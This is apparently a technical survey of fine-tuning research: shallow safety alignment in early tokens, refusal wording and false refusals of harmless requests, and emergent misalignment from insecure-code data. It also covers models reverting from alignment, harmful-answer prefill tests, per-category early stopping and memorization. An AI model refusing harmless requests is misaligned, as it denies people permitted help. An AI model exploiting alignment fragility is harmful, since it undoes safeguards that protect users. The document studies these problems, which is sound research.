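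The measured probabilities were much lower than that. Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language and treat their data as support for a softer version of the assumption. But when ε is 0.5, the factor is 1, and the bound is too loose to rule anything out. A token with a probability of 0.5 still has a logit gradient of at least 0.5, by the formula in the first section. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem does not show that it is strong enough in real models.

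*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens, and extends this to reinforcement learning and preference training. It adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so parameters that affect those tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), most of what alignment adds is in the first token positions, and much of it is style. An opening such as "To find" leads the model into a step-by-step answer.

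The pattern is not specific to alignment data, though. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on database queries and on dialogue summaries, and in both cases the gradients were largest on the first few tokens. They attribute this to the chat model favoring a friendly opening such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training answers began directly. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the ranking test of Lin and colleagues on reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions kept the same top token, close to the 77.7% for Llama-2's chat model. After GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, 95.1% did. The training method therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the data concerns safety.

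The changes can also extend beyond the start of a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, which raised the divergence on later tokens. When they started the model's response with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% before this training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions peaks around the decision and fades afterwards.

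Content also has some effect of its own. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which a student model and its safer teacher diverged. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these but accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence, about 2.3 times as much per token as the rest. A model whose later predictions look unaligned may still have information about harmfulness that token losses alone would not reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's internal state at the marker separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last generated token.

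### How the wording of refusals affects what a model learns

The stock phrases in refusals can affect a model's behavior well beyond what their share of the tokens would suggest. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains the problem. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. The table shows the share of requests that the trained models complied with. A higher share is better for the harmless requests, which only resemble harmful ones.

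| Model and form of refusal | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest-Safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement first, then rationale | 2% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rationale first, statement last | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rationale only | 2% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, statement first, then rationale | 1% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, rationale first, statement last | 3% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, rationale only | 4% | 75% |

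Moving the statement to the end, with almost the same wording, was enough to reduce false refusals. Llama complied with 80% of the harmless requests when the rationales named the requested action, compared with 66% when they were generic. The specific rationales also made it slightly less safe, raising its compliance on a second set of harmful requests from 2% to 5%. Kim and Kim do not report losses, but a fixed opening is easy to learn, so a low loss on refusals may partly reflect a learned phrase that also makes the model refuse too often.

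Before safety training, stock refusals may be harder for a model to predict than other safety responses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that rigid refusals had moderate to high perplexity under the base model, while the most natural safety responses had a perplexity below 3, or a mean loss below 1.1. Less natural responses tended to be retained less well, but the overall correlation between perplexity and retention was only 0.28 in magnitude. Refusals could start training with a higher loss than other safety data and end with a lower one because of their wording alone.

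### The same response under two prompts

Losses can differ between two datasets even when the responses are identical. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares two sets of coding examples that contain the same insecure code. The user just asks for code in the first set, but asks for insecure code for an educational purpose in the second. Earlier experiments found that fine-tuning on the first set made models broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the second did not.

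Giordani used the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to compute the loss on each code token, and treated each example's losses as a vector. He centered the vectors by subtracting a mean and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors from the same dataset were similar, and vectors from different datasets were roughly perpendicular or opposed. The gradients for one set of attention weights in the final layer showed the same pattern. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent expressed in the prompt as well as to the code.

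Centering could have produced some of this opposition. Suppose the two groups have average loss vectors of (2.1, 1.0) and (1.9, 1.0), with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Subtracting their shared mean leaves (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), with a similarity of −1. If Giordani subtracted a mean shared by both datasets, even a tiny difference between them could look like complete opposition. Reporting the uncentered similarities and the size of the differences would show whether centering had this effect.

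The paper also argues that misalignment after training on insecure code is a return to the base model's behavior. In one example, the base and misaligned models both assigned a much higher probability to a violent wish than the chat model did. The misaligned model's internal states also moved back toward the base model's in the deeper layers. However, Giordani measured this movement along the average difference between the chat and base models. That difference includes everything chat training changed, such as tone and formatting, so a loss of chat style could look like a loss of alignment.

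### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a general reason for such a return, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a data compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. If a model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together, adding a little new data worsens compression of both. By their theorem, compression of each dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. With 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression would worsen about 10,000 times as fast for the alignment data.

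Their first experiment compared training losses directly. They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' answers in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. In a second experiment, models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but became less safe after training on a few unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly and then leveled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

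These results are consistent with elasticity but do not establish it. The loss comparison uses different target texts in the two directions, and the earlier version's answers may be easier to predict. Subtracting each text's loss under the model that wrote it would test this. In the second experiment, the unsafe examples directly teach unsafe behavior, so the model may be learning from them rather than returning to its pretrained behavior. The theorem describes one model compressing all the data together, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning happen in sequence. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

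Other explanations do not rely on dataset size. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that models revert along a persistent direction set early in training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content, meaning how the loss varies with the parameters. It concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parameters without erasing it. The fragility may also not be specific to safety. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) states that pretraining creates a broad basin of parameter settings that preserve basic abilities, and that fine-tuning for safety, mathematics or coding creates a more specific basin inside it.

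### Curvature

A model can also lose a fine-tuned behavior quickly because the loss curves steeply around the parameters it has reached. For a small update d, the change in the loss on the fine-tuning data is approximately:

change in loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of that loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes the curvature. When the model has learned the fine-tuning data well, g is close to zero and the second term can dominate. Along a single direction, an update of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 1 if the curvature is 200.

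*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measured both terms in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pretraining data, then continued on pretraining data alone. The curvature term contributed more to the change in loss on the narrow data when that data had made up a larger share of the mix. The curvature was high specifically along the direction of the later updates. Pretraining data can therefore undo a behavior even when its gradient does not conflict with that of the fine-tuning data. This also suggests why mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning makes the result more durable, although such a small model is weak evidence about large ones.

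*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory for models that start out aligned. The theory assumes that safety depends on a few directions with high curvature and that the first update on a harmless task barely moves the model along them. As training continues, the task's gradient changes direction and moves the model further along them. The distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the decline in alignment grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, the decline therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the decline by 16.

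Experiments by Springer and colleagues support only part of this. The curvature was concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, a score measuring how far the parameters had moved along those directions was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that an earlier method had selected as likely to do damage. The score also did not clearly track harm under LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They did not measure the turning of the gradient because it required too much computation.

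If curvature matters, two data categories could have identical loss distributions at the end of training, yet the model could forget one much faster than the other. A developer could test for this by briefly training a copy of the model on pretraining text and measuring the loss on both categories again.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

One experiment could largely determine whether refusals have unusual losses because of their content. It would need a control for each competing explanation and about 2,000 examples per category, enough to estimate the 95th percentile of the loss reasonably precisely.

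| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Length | Compare responses within the same narrow ranges of length |
| Author | Have the same two models write responses in every category |
| Stock openings | Write each refusal with and without a standard opening |
| Repetition | Give every category a similar variety of responses |
| Prompt | Score the same response after different prompts |
| Exposure | Show each example equally often and score held-out ones too |

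*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) tried to compare training on refusals with training on answers, but one set of refusals repeated a single text and the other had only 154 distinct texts, compared with 1,000 distinct answers. Because of this repetition, the paper leaves the comparison unresolved and recommends writing a varied refusal for every prompt. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the response, researchers could score both refusals and answers for both harmful and harmless requests. Lyu and colleagues used a dataset of 256 harmful requests that already contains both kinds of response, which would supply the harmful half of this comparison.

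The researchers would score every example before and after training and report both raw and excess loss, with the first five tokens separate from the rest. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adjusts for position by subtracting the average divergence at each position from the divergence of the tokens that occur there. Applying the same subtraction to losses would show whether "cannot" is hard to predict in itself or only because it tends to come early.

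Length, wording or authorship would explain the difference between refusals and chat if it disappeared under these controls. Any remaining difference would be evidence that content affects the loss. Documents about character or values would need a separate comparison, because they may have no standard opening and results for refusals may not apply to them. The controls could also remove typical features of real refusals, which are often short and repetitive, so a developer who wants to know how refusals behave in an actual mixture would need the unmatched losses too.

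## How to tell when one category overfits before the others

A category overfits when further training improves the model's predictions on that category's training examples but worsens its performance on held-out examples of the same kind. Categories in one mixture can reach this point at very different times, so a single stopping point leaves some overtrained and others undertrained. Worse performance can mean higher held-out loss or worse behavior, but the two often don't occur together. Held-out loss may start rising several epochs before accuracy peaks.

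### One stopping point for many categories

Most developers train on every category for the same number of epochs. *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists two epochs for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and four for Magistral. Nemotron-4 is an exception, trained for one epoch on code and then three on general data.

Koh and colleagues define a category's best stopping point as the point in training when accuracy on its held-out examples peaks. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on an equal mixture of ten datasets. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT (algebra problems) and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ (science questions). Average accuracy across all ten datasets peaked after three epochs, when the model had trained on AQUA-RAT for 2.4 times as long as was best for that dataset. Across the models they tried, some datasets showed no overfitting even after ten epochs.

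Held-out performance on a category can fall because of forgetting as well as overfitting. If training loss on the category is also rising, the model is forgetting it, probably because updates from other categories are overwriting what it learned. More training on the category would then help, whereas it would make overfitting worse. Distinguishing the two requires both training and held-out losses for the category. *DomainPilot* labels every token with its domain and adds up the training loss for each domain at every step, which slows training by less than 1%.

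### Dropping one category at a time

The method that Koh and colleagues propose, mSFT, removes categories from the mixture as they peak:

1. Train on all remaining categories for a fixed budget, such as three epochs, and measure each category's held-out accuracy every quarter of an epoch.
2. Find the category whose accuracy peaked first.
3. Return the whole model to the checkpoint at that peak.
4. Drop that category and repeat from step 1 with the others.

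If no category peaks before the budget runs out, the developer continues training from the latest checkpoint with the same mixture. Going back to the checkpoint where a category peaked undoes the overtraining on that category, which is then dropped, but the model has to repeat some of its training on the others. For example, if algebra peaks at 1.25 epochs in a three-epoch budget, the developer discards the last 1.75 epochs.

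A simpler version needs only one search, in which the developer trains on everything and notes when each category peaks. The developer then starts again from the base model and drops each category at its recorded time. Koh and colleagues expected these times to become inaccurate, because dropping a category changes the model's later updates. To test this, they trained a model until the first dataset peaked, then split the run into two branches, one with all ten datasets and the other with the remaining nine. The best stopping points for those nine differed between the branches by 0.91 epochs on average.

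The main comparison used 1,800 training and 200 held-out examples from each dataset and six base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What it does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Uses one stopping point for all data | 61.9% |
| Per-example early stopping | Skips examples whose loss has stabilized | 62.5% |
| CoBa | Reweights the categories' losses so that they converge at similar rates | 63.1% |
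| Single search | Drops each category at its recorded peak | 63.4% |
| mSFT | Searches again after every drop | 63.7% |

mSFT beat standard training on all six models, by between 0.6 and 4.4 points. The single search achieved 1.5 points of the 1.8-point average gain, so giving each category its own stopping point seems to matter much more than correcting for the shift. Some of the shift may also be noise. At an accuracy of 75%, a score from 200 examples has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can easily move the peak of a nearly flat curve by an epoch. Comparing two branches that both keep all ten datasets but use different random seeds would show how much of the 0.91 is chance.

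On average, mSFT took 63% more computation than ten epochs of standard training and about 4.4 times the storage. With a budget of one epoch, it took less computation than standard training on all four of the smaller models.

None of the ten datasets contains refusals or other alignment data, and mSFT uses accuracy, not loss, to decide when to stop training on a dataset. Applying it to refusals would require a different score, because a model can refuse more harmful requests while also refusing more harmless ones, and the two rates may be best at different times. Koh and colleagues also found that accuracy on a dropped dataset usually fell a little afterwards, which may be acceptable for science questions but not for refusals of dangerous requests. They tried keeping every category and giving those that peaked early a smaller share from the start, but this scored only 62.1%. A different compromise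 would be to keep a small share of refusals in the training data after their peak. Whichever option a developer chooses, the refusal tests need to continue until the end of the run.

### Stopping on single examples

Per-example early stopping applies the same idea to individual examples. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-dependent Early Stopping*, argue that no single loss threshold can show when a model has learned an example, because some examples have a higher minimum loss than others. They check whether the loss has stabilized instead, using its second difference over three epochs:

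second difference = current loss − 2 × previous loss + loss before that

If an example's loss is 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.3, the second difference (0.9 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.3) is 0.2, so training on the example continues. If the losses are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, the second difference is zero, and the example counts as "mastered". The training program then skips the example's update but still computes its loss. On image classification, this reduced the number of examples that needed updates by 10% to 50% without lowering accuracy.

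In *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) point out that "mastered" means only that the loss is stable. A mislabeled refusal whose loss stays at 4 would qualify, although the model has not learned it. So would an example whose loss is falling steadily from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5, because its second difference is zero. To make such mistakes less likely, they require a small second difference for 15 epochs in a row and resume training on an example if its loss starts changing again. They set the threshold from the measured noise. If each recorded loss has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the second difference has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2² + 1²) × σ, or about 2.4σ. Their tests, too, used only images.

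The method works poorly for short fine-tuning runs. It needs three losses per example, so it cannot drop any examples in a two-epoch run that measures loss once per epoch. It also uses only training losses, so it cannot detect a decline on held-out examples. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation, 42% less than standard training in the comparison by Koh and colleagues.

### How far to trust a peak

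The highest point on an accuracy curve is partly due to luck. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) split the test questions in half and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

This affects the mSFT results, because Koh and colleagues used the same 200 held-out examples per dataset to choose checkpoints and to report accuracy. Standard training had a similar advantage, since they reported its best checkpoint too. But mSFT also uses those examples to decide when to drop each dataset, which gives it more chances to benefit from luck, so its true lead is probably somewhat smaller than 1.8 points.

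Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse still, giving accuracy 0.76 points below that of the last checkpoint across 75 runs. With about 300 separate validation examples, choosing by accuracy did about as well as keeping the last checkpoint (a difference of 0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.35).

Scores are noisier for small alignment categories. With 50 held-out harmful requests and a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, and a fall from 92% to 88% means only two more failures. A cautious rule would drop a category only after its score has fallen by more than the expected noise at two or more checkpoints in a row. A second held-out slice, not used in that decision, can then show whether dropping the category helped.

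### Over-memorization

A model's accuracy can stay the same while it gets worse in other ways. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* calls this over-memorization and compares the epoch 3 and epoch 10 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematics examples. The two had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, but the perplexity of the reference solutions was 4.5 times as high at epoch 10, a rise of 1.5 in mean loss.

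| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| The same with a neutral phrase added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |

The later model was more overconfident and less robust to small changes in the prompt. It also benefited less from repeated attempts, and was less likely to produce at least one correct answer when sampled three or more times per question. Its losses made it easier to tell which examples had been in the training data, which is different from reproducing them word for word.

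Held-out loss rises while accuracy holds because the training objective favors a single reference solution for each problem. Every update raises the probability of that solution's tokens and lowers the probability of all others, including those that begin equally valid solutions. The model still reaches the right answer by a method it knows, but the held-out reference solution often uses a different method, to which the model now assigns less probability.

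The evidence for worse generalization is weaker than it looks from the average. Almost half of the net decline on the six tests comes from one multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the models may have had trouble with the answer format. The later model did better on another test.

The best checkpoint can depend on how closely the test data resembles the training data. In the same setup, validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2 and validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9. The epoch 9 checkpoint scored higher than the epoch 2 checkpoint on tests similar to the training data (53.0% against 51.7%) but lower on less similar tests (67.9% against 70.6%). The study recommends taking the most accurate checkpoint within a limited range of perplexity. Averaging the weights from epochs 3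 and 10 also worked well, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six other tests. Harmful requests often differ from those in the training data, which is a reason to prefer the earlier checkpoint for refusals, although the study did not test refusals.

Its experiment closest to ordinary chat used open-ended instructions. Perplexity was lowest after one epoch, when the model's win rate against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, was 5.9%. After six epochs, perplexity had more than doubled, but the win rate had risen to 11.6%.

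### When rising held-out loss is a warning

Held-out loss can rise because the model becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this in an image classifier. After epoch 150, mean test loss rose markedly, but only because of images the model misclassified, while loss on correctly classified images kept falling. In a category where most answers are right, this would lengthen the upper tail of the loss distribution while the median continued to fall. Language models do not always follow this pattern. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, loss rose on correct answers too.

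Accuracy can improve even when the right answers become less probable. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a lower loss than the others. If the right option's loss rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the best wrong option's rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that this gap kept widening during pretraining after validation loss had started to rise.

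In fine-tuning on long tasks, too, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often not the one that performs best. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that accuracy stopped improving once the model predicted almost every training token correctly. With the total number of updates fixed, Olmo3-7B leveled off at about 38% accuracy from 16 epochs onward, while the smaller Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% with 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128. Near-perfect token accuracy on a category's training examples is therefore a good reason to consider stopping.

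The benefit of repetition may not carry over to refusals, which are usually short, because much of the gain came from learning to finish long answers. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers after one epoch on many examples, but about 89% after 32 epochs on fewer examples.

In other cases, a rising loss does accompany real damage. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that validation loss on business tasks began to rise after about two epochs. Further training did not improve the answers, and the model became worse at following general instructions, a skill outside the category whose loss was rising. For a fixed model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss correlated with higher quality (−0.38 to −0.88). Absolute losses were not comparable between datasets, so a warning threshold should use excess loss, measured against the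 base model.

A rising loss also matters if the model will later undergo reinforcement learning, where it learns from scored attempts at a task. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that extra epochs raised scores immediately after fine-tuning, but models with a higher held-out loss gained less from later reinforcement learning. Overconfidence is itself a fault if users or other software rely on the model's confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked individual outputs and found that, for several models, confidence often rose while quality fell.

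Temperature scaling can test whether a category's held-out loss is rising because the model is overconfident. It divides all the logits by one number, chosen to minimize loss on held-out data, which changes the model's confidence but not its top prediction. A developer could choose this number for each checkpoint on half of the category's held-out slice and compute the loss on the other half. If the loss no longer rises, the model was mostly overconfident. If it still rises, the model has become worse at ranking the possible next tokens or has settled on a narrow set of solutions, and the category needs closer inspection.

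### A decision table

The table applies to one category at a time, and only when the losses come from the same checkpoints and the changes are larger than the expected noise. For refusals, the behavior test should include both harmful and harmless requests.

| Training loss | Held-out median | Held-out tail | Behavior test | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Improving | The model is still learning | Continue |
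| Falling | Falling or flat | Rising | Steady or improving | Growing overconfidence | Continue, but read the worst examples and check calibration |
| Falling | Rising | Rising | Steady or improving | Possible over-memorization | Test unfamiliar prompts and variety; prefer an earlier checkpoint if either is worse |
| Falling | Falling or flat | Rising | Worsening | Failure on one kind of example | Find what the failures share before changing the whole category |
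| Falling | Rising | Rising | Worsening | Overfitting | Return to an earlier checkpoint and drop or reduce the category |
| Near zero | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat | Little left to learn from this data | Stop training on the category or add new examples |
| High and flat | High and flat | High and flat | Poor | The model is not learning the category | Check the labels, loss mask and learning rate |
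| Rising | Rising | Rising | Worsening | Forgetting | Restore or increase the category's share |

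## How to find the examples a model will memorize

A language model can memorize individual training examples long before a whole category shows signs of overfitting. Which examples count as memorized depends on the definition. Text that a model reproduces word for word is mostly text it learned easily or saw in many near-copies, while examples it can predict only because it trained on them tend to be rare and unusual. High loss on an example before fine-tuning is therefore a poor sign that the model will later recite it. Both kinds of memorization differ from over-memorization, the loss of robustness and variety described in the previous section.

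### Verbatim and counterfactual memorization

To test for verbatim memorization, researchers usually give the model the beginning of a training example and have it continue the text by choosing the most probable token at every step. They count the example as memorized if the output matches the original continuation exactly. The test cannot distinguish a continuation the model has stored from one it would have predicted anyway, such as the next few numbers in a count.

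Counterfactual memorization corrects for this by comparing models that trained on the example with models that did not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it for a training example x as:

memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which researchers trained 400 models on different subsets of the data. The texts with high memorization scores were generally unconventional, such as text in capitals, tables, bulleted lists and multilingual text.

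Verbatim recitation and counterfactual score can disagree in both directions. If a privacy notice appears 500 times in the training data, the model may recite it perfectly, but each copy has a counterfactual score near zero because removing one would change almost nothing. If only one refusal mentions an obscure helpline, the model may learn the helpline's name from that example alone. The example would then have a high counterfactual score on the name, even if the model never reproduces the full refusal.

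Developers can estimate counterfactual memorization by splitting the mixture into two random halves, fine-tuning one model on each half and computing the loss of every example under both models. The difference between the loss from the model that trained on an example and the loss from the model that did not is noisy for a single example, but its average over a few hundred refusals would show how much of their low training loss depends on having seen those particular refusals. This is a form of excess loss with a stricter reference, because the reference model has also learned the category's general style.

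A model can also learn the facts in a text without memorizing its wording. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on invented events and tested them with questions about those events. Structured lists of the facts improved the answers least, even though the models saw these lists more often than the longer documents. Varied documents about the same events worked better. For documents about a model's character, where the aim is to teach the content, varied wording may be more useful than many repetitions of one text.

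### Why models may need to memorize rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by Vitaly Feldman, argues that a model cannot reach close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing. The argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each example:

1. The data consists of many subpopulations, and rare ones together make up a significant share of it.
2. The subpopulations are so different that a model cannot do well on one without having seen an example from it.
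3. If the training set contains only one example from a subpopulation, the model has to memorize its label, because no other example helps to predict it.
4. The model has no way to tell such an example from a meaningless outlier or a labeling error.
5. It therefore has to fit all isolated examples, useless ones included, to do well on new data.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much having an image in the training set raised a classifier's chance of labeling it correctly. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 4,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100's 50,000 labeled training images. For 18,099 images, the increase was more than 25 percentage points. A shortcut that retrained only the last layer was 720 times as fast but found just 38 such images.

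They then searched for memorized training images that clearly helped the model label a particular test image, and found 964. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 2.46 points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images that the removed images had helped the model label, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Of these 888, 774 depended strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts.

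The comparison with random images is somewhat unfair, because Feldman and Zhang chose the 964 images for their effect on the same test set. But images chosen only for their high memorization scores were also more valuable than random ones. The strongest effects came from near-duplicates and photos taken together, but over 80% of the pairs had weaker links, mostly between images that only looked alike.

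It is unclear how far these results apply to alignment data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theory may not hold for more typical datasets, and that memorizing may lower accuracy if many labels are wrong. A label is also much simpler than a written response, and a model could learn to refuse a rare kind of request without learning the wording of the refusal. If the theory applies, the only example of a rare harmful request could be among the most valuable in its category. A filter that removes hard-to-predict examples would probably remove it.

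### Predicting verbatim memorization before fine-tuning

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) show in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* that, before training a model, developers can identify much of the text it will recite. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B for one epoch on six kinds of text, using a million 128-token sequences per run. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly, and they excluded sequences that the base model could already complete.

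For every sequence, they computed six features from the text and the base model:

- how well the text compresses
- its perplexity
- the variance of its token losses
- its gradient norm
- how much its loss falls after one gradient step on that sequence alone
- the same fall as a share of the starting loss

They discarded each one-step update before testing the next sequence. They then trained a classifier on the results of one completed fine-tuning run to predict memorization from the features. The method therefore needs one earlier run, but that run can use other data or another model.

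The table shows AUCs for Pythia-1.4B. An AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random memorized sequence above a random non-memorized one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the classifier's data so that it could not succeed just by spotting copies.

| Text | Memorized | Compressibility only | Loss features | Gradient features | All features |
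|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| Code (The Stack) | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Email (Enron) | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

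Gradient features beat loss features on five of the six datasets, but usually by a small margin. Loss features need only a forward pass, so a developer who has already recorded baseline losses gets most of the benefit without further computation.

Borkar and colleagues also tested two uses of the classifier. In the first, a developer inspects only the sequences with the highest predicted risk. Recall is the share of all memorized sequences found this way, measured on a separate set of one million sequences. In the second, the developer removes the riskiest 10% of sequences before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It omits email because the first run had used up that dataset.

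| Text | Recall in top 1% | Recall in top 10% | Memorized, full data | Memorized, random 10% removed | Memorized, riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| Books | 85.4% | 95.5% | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 71.5% | 96.7% | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Code | 29.3% | 86.0% | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Conversations | 9.0% | 37.1% | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

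Even when recall is high, most flagged sequences can be ones the model did not memorize. On web pages, only 2.4% of the top 1% were memorized, so a developer would have to check 10,000 flagged sequences to find about 240. On conversations, 41.8% of the top 1% were memorized. Recall there was low partly because almost 5% of all the sequences were memorized, so even a perfect top 1% could have contained only about a fifth of them.

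Removing the riskiest 10% had little effect on general performance. Perplexity on held-out text of the same kind rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points. Some of the reduction in memorization is automatic, since the model cannot memorize sequences it never sees. The benchmarks would not show worse performance on a small category. Refusals often share stock phrases, so many might be in the riskiest 10%. A developer should therefore check how much of each alignment category the filter would remove.

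### Four routes to memorization

Borkar and colleagues divided the memorized sequences by how easily the base model could learn them. One group had a starting loss below 0.1 per token. They ranked each remaining sequence against others with a similar starting loss, by how much its loss fell after one gradient step. They classed the top quarter as fast, the middle half as moderate and the bottom quarter as slow.

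For Pythia, 6% to 23% of memorized sequences had a low starting loss, depending on the dataset. On every dataset except conversations, the largest group was sequences whose loss fell quickly, at 39% to 61% of those memorized, while only 3% to 9% had a loss that fell slowly. The slow group is the hardest to predict because its sequences look much like those the model does not memorize.

Earlier training explains part of the difference. Pythia's pretraining data is public, and sequences that started with a low loss shared by far the most eight-token phrases with it. Sequences whose loss fell quickly usually shared the second most.

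Among sequences that are about equally easy to learn, repetition in the fine-tuning data largely separates those the model memorizes from those it does not. In the mathematics data, Borkar and colleagues counted how often the eight-token phrases in each sequence occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning set. The median was about 4,700 for memorized sequences whose loss fell quickly, and 35 for non-memorized sequences with a similar starting loss and a similar fall. One memorized sequence, a standard notice from a test-preparation website, had a starting loss of 4.3, but the model learned it because it appeared on many pages.

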